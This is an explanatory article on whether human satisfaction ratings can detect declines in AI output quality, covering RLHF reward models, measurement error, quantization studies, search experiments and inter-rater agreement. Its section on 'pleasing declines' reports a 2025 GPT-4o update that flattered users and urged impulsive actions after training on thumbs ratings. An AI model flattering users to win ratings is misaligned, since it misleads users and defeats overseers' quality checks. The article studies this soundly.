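# Can human satisfaction ratings detect a decline in the quality of AI model outputs?

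## What do satisfaction ratings measure, and what would it mean to detect a decline?

A satisfaction rating is a person's judgment of how good or pleasing an AI system's output is. Companies that build large language models (programs that learn from text to write answers, code and summaries) collect these ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users. They use the ratings to train new models, decide which version to release, and check for problems after release. Each of these uses relies on ratings falling when outputs get worse. But a rating also depends on who gives it, the scale used, and whether the rater can see the fault.

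### Kinds of rating

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to clear old accounts out of a database. The chatbot replies with a correct command, which deletes only the accounts marked inactive, and a sentence of explanation. The user presses thumbs up. An annotator gives the same answer a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a Likert-type rating. The annotator might give it 83 on a slider from 0 to 100, or compare it with a second answer to the same question and pick the better one, which is a pairwise preference. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and 50% means that neither system is preferred overall.

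Each of these formats loses different information. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish an excellent answer from an adequate one. A slider can, but two people may give the same answer an 83 and a 70. A pairwise preference avoids that problem because the same person judges both answers, but it doesn't measure absolute quality. If both answers get worse together, the preference may stay the same, so a win rate shows a decline only if the other system doesn't change.

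### Where developers use ratings

The heaviest use is in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people will probably rate highly. People cannot rate every output that a model produces during training, so developers first train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments, and use its score as the target. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the whole cycle for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see alternative replies and rank them by how engaging they are. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is taken to be

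$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the replies that annotators chose score higher than the ones they rejected as often as possible. The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

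Meta also trained smaller models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue chatting within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples. All of these scores are predictions, and they can differ from what people do. One version of the chat model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on prompts from user traffic, but with real users, one of Meta's two engagement measures was flat and the other fell by 2.9%.

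Before releasing a new version, developers ask people to evaluate it. Meta's annotators compared each early version with the previous one, and the new version's win rate was between 50.2% and 52.5%. After the product launched, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users one of two versions and compare the results, to measure how much people used the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes A/B tests whose outcomes include thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences.

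Public leaderboards rank models by pairwise preferences. On Arena, the best known, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes before the site reveals their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which it can extend to account for style. Arena also lets companies test unreleased models under codenames, so the votes can influence which version they release.

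Ratings carry less information once a system is in service. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* calls this "a simple product satisfaction metric" and distinguishes it from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The survey records only the rating unless the user agrees to share a transcript, so a fall in the average would give few clues to its cause. Many teams have few other ways to measure quality. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in depth and found that 75% had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs). The builders of those systems relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

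### Quality needs a standard of its own

Quality degradation here means a fall in how well outputs serve a stated purpose, judged by some standard other than the rating being tested. If quality meant whatever people rate highly, ratings would detect every decline by definition. The separate standard can be correctness against a known answer, review by experts who have time to check, or the outcome of the task, such as whether the code ran or whether the customer had to call again.

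This separation is familiar in the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they cannot observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the same sort of problem, and that evaluators should examine whether an instrument measures the concept they care about before they trust its numbers. For example, Arena, under its earlier name LMArena, described its leaderboard as showing which models "people genuinely prefer". That is reasonable to measure, but it is different from measuring which models are right.

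Independent standards have faults too. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. They compared reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings, given between March and August 2026, with support tickets, which were independent of the reviewers. Scores adjusted for differences between reviewers rose over this period, while tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The agreement is encouraging, but only some people who encounter a fault complain, and the mix of candidates changed over the summer. Zhang and Esposito claim only that both measures indicate the same direction of change in quality.

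### Sensitivity, reliability and validity

Sensitivity is how much, and how dependably, a rating changes when quality changes by a given amount. Reliability is the share of variation in ratings that reflects differences between outputs rather than rater noise. Validity is whether the rating measures the quality it is assumed to measure. A rating can do poorly on any one of these and well on the other two, though people often use "accurate" to cover all three.

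A rating can be reliable and valid but not sensitive enough to detect a decline. Suppose people give a thumbs up or down to a batch of answers, some excellent and some useless. Everyone agrees on which deserve a thumbs up, and the useless ones don't get it, so the ratings are both reliable and valid. If the excellent answers become merely good, they still get a thumbs up and the total doesn't change. Detailed checklists can have the same weakness. On the test channel where the interviewing firm tried out changes, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while an index built from nine groups of technical checks barely moved. A real fault is likely because engineers were reworking the reconnection code around that time, although the overall impression began falling three weeks before the first of those changes.

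In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams, four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of inter-rater reliability on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was close to zero because it counts differences between raters' averages as disagreement. A single score from an unknown rater would be nearly useless here. But every rater scored every submission, so differences in strictness didn't bias the comparison between stages, and all four rated early-stage submissions higher than later-stage ones.

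A rating can also be consistent and wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), on automated essay scoring, defines the dependability of a score as "consistency, not correctness", and the distinction also applies to human raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in model outputs. The crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other, even on factual errors. In a second experiment, the researchers carefully checked a sample of outputs themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and had missed more of them when the text sounded confident. Agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be missing the same errors.

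### The measurement equation

A simple model shows where each problem comes in:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{rater severity} + \text{noise}$$

Zhang and Esposito treat a rater's impression of an output as the sum of quality, severity and noise. Quality is the state of the system at the time, severity is a constant for each rater (negative for a strict one), and noise covers everything particular to one output or one moment. The rater then has to convert this sum to a point on the scale. Suppose a rater feels that one answer is worth 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that next month's is worth 4.6. If the rater rounds to the nearest whole number, both get a 5.

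Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, have a more exact version. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for tests of people, gives the odds that a rater chooses step k and not the step below it:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

Applied to AI outputs, θ is the quality of the system, δ the difficulty of the prompt, λ the severity of the rater (higher for stricter raters) and τ the threshold for reaching step k. The odds of a 5 over a 4 shrink by a factor of about 2.7 if quality drops by one unit, and by the same factor if a rater who is one unit stricter takes over. We cannot use the ratings alone to distinguish these two changes unless raters overlap.

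Averaging over more ratings reduces the noise, which includes ordinary disagreement and chance differences in which outputs each person rates. The severity term covers differences in strictness and standards that shift over the months, and collecting more ratings from the same people does not reduce it. In Zhang and Esposito's data, two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. A pairwise preference removes the severity term because the same person judges both answers with the same strictness.

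Ceiling effects, where most ratings sit at the top of the scale, come from the steps. So do response styles such as a preference for extreme scores, which amount to personal thresholds. A fault that raters overlook, or even enjoy, is a problem with the quality term, because the sum includes quality as it appears to the rater. When that differs from quality by the independent standard, collecting more ratings makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error.

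### Visible, hidden and pleasing declines

The database answer can get worse in three different ways. In a visible decline, the command breaks off halfway or the chatbot repeats itself, and ratings should fall because anyone can see the problem. Willison (2026) relays a real case in which a bug in Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning and made it "seem forgetful and repetitive".

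In a hidden decline, answers stay fluent but their content becomes wrong. For example, a chatbot might give a command for deleting inactive accounts but leave out the condition that limits it to those accounts, so a user who runs it deletes every account. This example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), for which the researchers had a model insert small errors into sound answers. Other errors included naming the wrong software library, reversing a logical test, and swapping cause and effect. The researchers used the altered answers to test language models as judges, so the results do not show how often people would notice the errors. But raters who did not notice them would have no reason to lower their scores, so the ratings would stay the same.

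In a pleasing decline, outputs get worse in a way that users like. For example, a chatbot might praise the user's tidy approach and agree that there is no need for a backup. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the sycophancy. Ratings can rise during this kind of decline, and a team that watches only the ratings would then count the change as a success.

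### Misses, false alarms and sampling error

Detecting a decline requires a rule, for example that engineers investigate when the share of thumbs up drops below 78%. A miss is a real fall in quality that does not trigger the rule, which can happen when reviewers don't notice the decline. A false alarm occurs when the rule is triggered although quality has not fallen, for example because a stricter reviewer has joined the team. Raising the threshold to 79% catches more real declines but also causes more false alarms.

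Chance alone produces both errors, because any set of ratings is a sample. If a share p of n independent ratings is positive, the standard error of that share, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either side. With 400 ratings, 80% of them positive, the standard error is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from 76% to 84%. A reading of 78% the following week could easily be luck. Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings. The formula also assumes independence, and a thousand thumbs from fifty heavy users carry less information than a thousand from different people.

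By this arithmetic, it takes about 1,600 independent comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 52.5% from 50%. That was the highest rate Meta's annotators gave a new version over the previous one. The lowest, 50.2%, would take about 250,000. Arena's scores have the same kind of uncertainty. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news round-up from 凤凰网, includes Arena's table for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 ± 10 points from 4,262 votes, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 ± 5 from 27,193. On the usual Elo scale, a 7-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51%. The combined margin on the difference is about 11 points, so it was unclear which of the two voters preferred.

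The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable when a rate is near 0% or 100%. The interviewing firm's own summary showed no critical failures in its last batch, which contained 35 recordings, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. Zhang and Esposito's adjusted estimate for the previous batch was 2.5%. At that rate, 35 recordings would contain no critical failures about 41% of the time.

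## Do ratings fall when a system is made worse on purpose?

A direct way to test whether ratings detect a decline is to damage a system deliberately and see if its ratings fall. When ratings of a live service stay flat, raters may have missed a decline, or there may have been none. An experimenter who damaged the system can more easily tell which is true. Only a few experiments have done this with language models and human raters. Most of them used quantization, which compresses a model and is already used by developers to save money.

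### Quantization as a controlled decline

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers usually store in 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. In the simplest version, a group of weights W shares one step size Δ, and the computer stores each weight as a whole number of steps:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|W|}{2^{N-1}-1}, \qquad W_Q = \text{round}\left(\frac{W}{\Delta}\right)$$

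Storing a model's weights in fewer bits rounds them more coarsely. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. With 4 bits, the stored numbers run from −7 to 7 and the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 comes back as 0.30. With 8 bits, they run from −127 to 127, and the same weight comes back as 0.342. We should expect more damage at 4 bits than at 8. But rounding doesn't always make answers worse, so unchanged ratings count as a failure to detect a decline only if another measure shows one.

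The best-known test with human raters is in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Cohere, a language model company, quantized its 103-billion-parameter model Command R+. Native speakers of five languages then compared answers from the original and the quantized versions. Each language had 150 prompts written to be harder than public benchmarks and 150 easier ones from Dolly, a public dataset. Annotators saw the two answers in random order, scored each from 1 to 5, and then chose the better one or marked a tie.

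The table shows how often the quantized model won, in percent. A model that had lost nothing would win about 50%.

| Version | Prompts | French | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | harder | 46.3 | 50.3 | 53.7 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 8-bit | easier | 50.3 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| 4-bit | harder | 41.7 | 47.7 | 42.0 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| 4-bit | easier | 45.3 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 45.0 |

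Marchisio and colleagues report these results as relative drops. At 4 bits, annotators reported a 16.0% drop in Japanese performance on the harder prompts, but automatic tests showed a drop of only 1.7%. Across the four languages other than English, annotators reported an average drop of 10.5% on harder prompts and 4.1% on easier ones. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics "severely underestimate" the damage.

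### How much weight can the 16% bear?

The two Japanese figures are on different scales. The 1.7% is an average relative fall in test scores, while the 16.0% comes from the win rate W:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{W - 50\%}{50\%}$$

A 16% drop therefore means a win rate of 42%. If a tie counts as half a win, the 4-bit model lost 16 more comparisons than it won in every 100. The drop measures how often its answers were worse, but not how much worse. If every 4-bit answer were very slightly worse and annotators always noticed, the drop would be 100%, even though a benchmark score might hardly change.

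Marchisio and colleagues encouraged annotators to avoid ties but don't explain how they counted any remaining ties. They probably counted each one as half a win, because the French win rate of 41.7% equals 62.5 wins from 150 prompts, and several other win rates in the table also include half a win.

The automatic average also hides a larger loss that the tests found in one skill, mathematics. The average combines multiple-choice questions, translation, school mathematics, and a check that the model replies in the right language. Accuracy on the mathematics questions in Japanese fell from 63.0% to 58.0%, a relative drop of 7.9%. Without the mathematics, the average drop in Japanese is only 0.4%.

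GPT-4 also compared the same pairs of answers, and its preferences showed a drop of 15.3% in Japanese, close to the annotators' 16.0%. On the harder prompts, the average drop over the four languages was 12.1% for GPT-4, 10.5% for the annotators and 7.7% for a reward model. Much of the gap between 1.7% and 16.0% therefore seems to come from comparing free-form answers side by side, whether people or a model compares them. GPT-4 and the annotators match much less closely on individual languages, though. In Spanish, GPT-4's preferences showed a drop of 16.6% and the annotators' showed 4.6%.

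Chance may explain some of these differences. With 150 prompts and a win rate of 42%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 50%. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, the interval would run from about 35% to 49%. The Japanese result is thus only just distinguishable from no loss. It is also one of 30 human win rates, because annotators judged a third version in which the model's intermediate values were also rounded to 8 bits. In 30 comparisons between identical models, we'd expect one or two results this far from 50%. The French and Japanese drops that the researchers highlight are the two largest of the 30.

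The 8-bit results are consistent with noise. Japanese improved by 7.4% on the harder prompts while Korean fell by 12.0%, and I see no obvious reason why the same slight rounding would help one and hurt the other. Both win rates are within 8 points of 50%, which is about the margin of error for 150 prompts. The ten 8-bit win rates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, close to the 4 or so expected from chance alone. They average 49.3%, so annotators found no clear loss in quality. Scores on the automatic tests also barely changed, falling by 0.2% on average.

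The 4-bit results are more conclusive when pooled. Nine of the ten win rates are below 50%, and the average is 46.2%. If all 1,500 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 49%. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the harder prompts were translations of the same English originals, and a prompt that causes problems in French may also cause them in Korean. Still, this is reasonable evidence that people can detect the loss of quality from 4-bit quantization. The evidence that Japanese speakers noticed a particularly large loss is much weaker.

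Marchisio and colleagues also made a more heavily damaged 4-bit version, which used a single step size for each column of weights instead of a separate one for each small group, as in the other 4-bit version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the drop on the harder prompts was 25.9%. Human comparisons of this version would have been a better test of sensitivity, but they report none, so we can't tell whether people's preferences would have fallen further as the damage increased.

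### Later tests of compressed models

More recent work supports the difference between 8 and 4 bits, at least on automatic measures. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (Gowda, 2026) compressed Google's Gemma 3 12B for translation in three language directions. The 8-bit versions showed no loss distinguishable from noise, and the 4-bit versions showed a small loss. Automatic metrics disagreed about the 4-bit versions, so Gowda chose the main metric based on earlier evidence of how well metrics match human judgments.

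It is less certain whether quality falls more in some languages than in others. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Borgersen and Goodwin quantized Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in 2025 and found no significant effect of language. They used only automatic benchmarks, so their result doesn't settle whether human raters would notice a difference between languages.

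The same paper describes "answer flips", which help explain how average accuracy can stay level while a model changes. If quantization makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Earlier researchers found that models with many flips also did worse at free-form writing, as judged by GPT-4. But a flip isn't always a sign of damage, because even a mathematically lossless software change can alter some outputs by changing how intermediate results are rounded.

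In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected human scores on a scale, which makes their study closer to ordinary satisfaction ratings. They asked models to explain their own decisions, for example why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. Then 48 native English speakers rated explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5, at full precision and quantized. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and again for coherence.

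Quantization lowered the ratings of explanations by up to 8.5% compared with full precision. On automatic measures, the quality of the explanations fell by up to 4.4%, and their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflected the model's reasoning, fell by up to 3.9%. So ratings of single outputs can fall when a model gets worse. Agreement between raters was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for ordinary explanations and 0.64 for counterfactual ones, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's decision.

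The size of the fall is uncertain, though. Participants rated 15 explanations each, 720 in all. If these were spread evenly over the three model sizes, six levels of precision and two kinds of explanation, each combination had about 20 ratings. An 8.5% fall from an average of 4 is about a third of a point. If ratings vary by about one point around their average, the standard error of a difference between two groups of 20 is also about a third of a point. "Up to 8.5%" is also the largest fall among many comparisons, and the largest tends to overstate the typical fall. The independent standard is inconsistent here too, because the 4-bit models did better than the originals on some automatic measures.

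Wang and colleagues also had language models rate the explanations. The models' ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ones. By contrast, GPT-4 closely matched Cohere's annotators on average. The two studies used different tasks and formats, so an automatic judge may not detect everything that people notice.

In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three raters with a background in social science sorted and ranked replies from chatbots that play a character, and the 4-bit versions of two small German-language models stayed competitive with the other systems. Three raters could easily miss a loss as small as the one in Cohere's pooled results, so this is weak evidence that the 4-bit versions lost no quality.

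*Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) can't show whether ratings fall when a model is quantized, because reviewers rated only the quantized models' code. They looked at 100 pieces of code from 4-bit models and rated the choice of names and fixed values as poor, acceptable or good. They rated 82% acceptable or good, but without ratings of the full-precision models' code, that could be a drop from, say, 95%, or no drop at all. The researchers did compare the two versions task by task when they counted faults with automatic code checkers.

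### Search engines made worse

Search engine researchers ran similar experiments years earlier to find out how much worse results could get before users were affected. They mostly measured what users did.

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, hired 33 people to find every answer to questions such as which US states and territories hold caucuses. Participants worked from ranked lists of news passages. To make each list, the researchers took the output of a real search system and corrected its errors one by one until the list reached a chosen accuracy, between 50% and 98%. They measured accuracy as the average share of irrelevant text ranked below a relevant piece of text.

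At the lowest accuracy, participants took about 58 minutes per question and found 38% of the answers, compared with about 40 minutes and 56% at the highest. From 60% to 90% accuracy, the number of answers found per minute was almost constant, so a search engine could presumably get considerably worse within that range without users becoming much less productive. The exact limits of the range are uncertain because different questions appeared at different accuracy levels. Allan and colleagues measured time, answers found and errors, but did not report satisfaction.

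*User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) used simpler tasks, including one in which people had to find a single relevant document. According to the summary in *User Adaptation* (Smith and Kantor, 2008), people with degraded systems finished just as quickly and succeeded just as often. One good result is enough for a task like this, so the rest of the list can get worse without affecting the outcome.

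Smith and Kantor tested how people cope with worse search results. They gave 36 participants 12 topics each and offered a $40 prize to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. All the participants believed they were using Google. For the middle four topics, one group saw results starting from Google's 300th, displayed as if they were the top results. A second group saw results from varying positions, usually around the 300th, and a control group saw normal results throughout.

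People who consistently got low-ranked results adapted by entering about 0.27 more queries per minute than the control group, after adjusting for how each group had searched before. Both groups with poor results also became better at spotting the few good sources that appeared. Smith and Kantor report that these groups found as many good sources as the control group, in the same amount of time. If a chatbot's users compensate in the same way, by rephrasing questions or trying again, a measure of whether they eventually got an answer would not show the extra work.

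However, it is too strong to say that people given consistently low-ranked results found "as many" good sources. They found 0.6 fewer per topic relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.4. The average across the whole experiment was only 1.7, so the loss may be large, but 36 participants were too few to establish it. The share of bad sources among those they chose also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group, a statistically significant increase. Participants filled in questionnaires before and after each search, but the published results contain no satisfaction ratings.

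Measures of user behaviour can even improve when a system gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and both were among Microsoft's main measures of progress. People had to search again because the results were bad, and they clicked more advertisements because these had become relatively more useful.

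Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the total number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 idle minutes. Satisfied users should come back more often, so sessions per user should rise with quality. Queries per session can rise because people are struggling, or fall because they have given up. The researchers therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure and advise against using total queries or revenue alone. Meta's prediction of whether a user will continue chatting within ten minutes is similarly ambiguous, since people may write again because they liked the reply or because it missed the point.

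The search experiments show that people can work around a decline in quality and that usage can rise during one. We can't tell from them whether a thumbs-up rate or a score from 1 to 5 would have fallen. Nobody asked Bing's users whether they were satisfied with the poor results, and they might well have given low ratings.

Kohavi and colleagues also recommend A/A tests, which would help in rating studies. Both groups in an A/A test get the same version, so any difference between them must come from chance or a fault in the experiment. A quantization study could do the same by having annotators compare two answers from the same full-precision model. Marchisio and colleagues assumed that this comparison would give a win rate of 50%. That is reasonable for the average, but running the comparison would have shown how far the win rate strays from 50% with 150 prompts.

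### Pairs and hard prompts

Across these experiments, people had the best chance of noticing a decline when they could see a good answer next to the worse one. In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so a difficult question affects both answers equally. The searchers saw only one list of results at a time, and someone who sees only a poor list may conclude that the topic is obscure. The code reviewers were in a similar position.

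Harder prompts should help too, because the two versions can differ more on them. When Marchisio and colleagues quantized a smaller, 35-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its average score on automatic tests in languages other than English fell by 2.8%, but its mathematics score fell by 13.1%. On easy prompts, both versions may produce nearly the same answer, so the annotator has to choose more or less at random.

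The human data also suggest, though not conclusively, that the 4-bit version of the larger model does worse on harder prompts. On average in the four languages other than English, it won 44.8% of comparisons on harder prompts and 48.0% on easier ones. That 3-point gap has a 95% margin of error of nearly 6 points, so it could be due to chance. In Korean and English, the model did worse on the easier prompts.

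Paired comparisons on hard prompts are therefore probably the most likely to detect a decline, and isolated scores on easy prompts the least likely. None of these studies reports both kinds of judgment on the same degraded outputs, so they don't show how large the difference is. Cohere's annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5 before choosing between them, but Marchisio and colleagues published only the preferences.

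## How far do raters agree, and does disagreement hide a decline?

People who rate the same AI output often disagree. Some of this disagreement is random, which makes a decline harder to detect, but it cancels out over many ratings. Adding more raters doesn't solve two other problems. Raters may want different things from an answer, and they may all make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

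The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs that two raters judge the same way. It is hard to interpret because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between thumbs up and thumbs down agree half the time. If both press thumbs up for 95% of answers without reading them, they agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

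Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree as often as expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

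Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, on the assumption that raters guess only occasionally. With two categories, the formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* reduces to P_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of thumbs up. AC2 is a version for ordered scales that counts ratings close to each other as partial agreement.

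These measures can differ widely on the same data. In each row below, two raters judge 100 answers and agree on 90. Each rater gives the thumbs down in 5 of the 10 disagreements.

| Both up | Both down | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

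Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It affects all measures of the same type as kappa, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 when one category makes up more than about 60% of cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, used AC1 for this reason.

The choice of agreement statistic can change how strongly raters appear to agree. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. A common verbal scale would label the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial", but the scale was made for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1 or comparing the two values.

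The low kappa in the last row is a useful warning when trying to detect a decline. The two raters never agree that an answer is bad, so their thumbs down may just be slips, and the high AC1 doesn't show this. However, kappa can change even when the raters' accuracy doesn't. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are good, but 0.45 if 95% are good.

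### Published agreement rates

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing two summaries made the same choice 72% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so this gives a kappa of about 0.44. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The labelers who supplied its training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, and calls this poor.

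Agreement depends on the outputs as well as the raters. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest summary comparisons but only 65% of the hardest. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), three annotators judged each comparison on a 7-point scale, and their agreement, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was near the bottom of that range when Llama 2 was compared with ChatGPT, which was about as good, and near the top when there was a clear winner. We should therefore expect low agreement, even from careful raters, if two versions of a model are almost equally good.

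Agreement rates also depend on whether ties are counted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. They agreed 81% of the time with ties excluded and 63% with ties included. Part of the gap is due to chance, because random agreement is 50% with two options and 33% with three. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is random agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures are about 0.62 without ties and 0.44 with them.

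More recent studies don't show a clear improvement in agreement, although many of them involve subjective tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five annotators compared a model's next message in a conversation with one by a professional writer. They judged whether the content and style matched, and whether the model's message was reasonable. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same judgment in about 25% of cases.

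The researchers also included random replies, which amount to a severe, deliberate decline in quality. Annotators gave these the lowest marks and agreed about them more than about any real model's replies. People therefore detected a very large drop in quality even with an average kappa of 0.33.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts rated analyses of financial reports, and the ratings varied more between raters than between outputs. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median reliability between experts was 0.53 for empathy but only 0.28 for fluency. Reliability may have been low for fluency because nearly all the replies were fluent, so experts had few real differences to detect.

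Agreement tends to be higher when raters have something to check an output against. Raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) agreed more about image generation, the only task with an external target, than about two open-ended tasks.

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports much higher agreement figures for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, comprehensibility and user satisfaction. AC2 between people and an automatic judge was 0.74 to 0.85, which the paper describes as comparable to agreement between people. But AC2 counts close scores as partial agreement and stays high when most scores are similar, so these raters didn't necessarily agree more than the raters in Subasic and colleagues' study.

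### What averaging can fix

Averaging removes random disagreement at a predictable rate. Let V be the variance in quality between outputs and E the variance of one rater's noise. The reliability of a single rater is then r = V/(V + E). The average of k independent raters has noise of only E/k, so its reliability is

$$r_k = \frac{V}{V + E/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed a test of spoken English in which about 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings. For fluency, a single rater had a reliability of 0.37. From that figure, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.64 for the average of three raters, 0.80 for seven and 0.98 for eighty.

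Uehara calculated the 0.37 from the reliability of the full panel, so the match at eighty raters doesn't test the formula. But the average correlation between two raters was 0.39, close to the 0.37 expected for one rater. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of language models' interpretations of text. Single raters had a modest reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, while the reliability of their averaged ratings was acceptable.

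Majority votes on pairwise preferences work in a similar way. In *Learning to summarize*, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If labelers and researchers all pick the better summary with the same probability q, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72% then means that each is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. Most of the disagreement between those labelers may therefore have been random.

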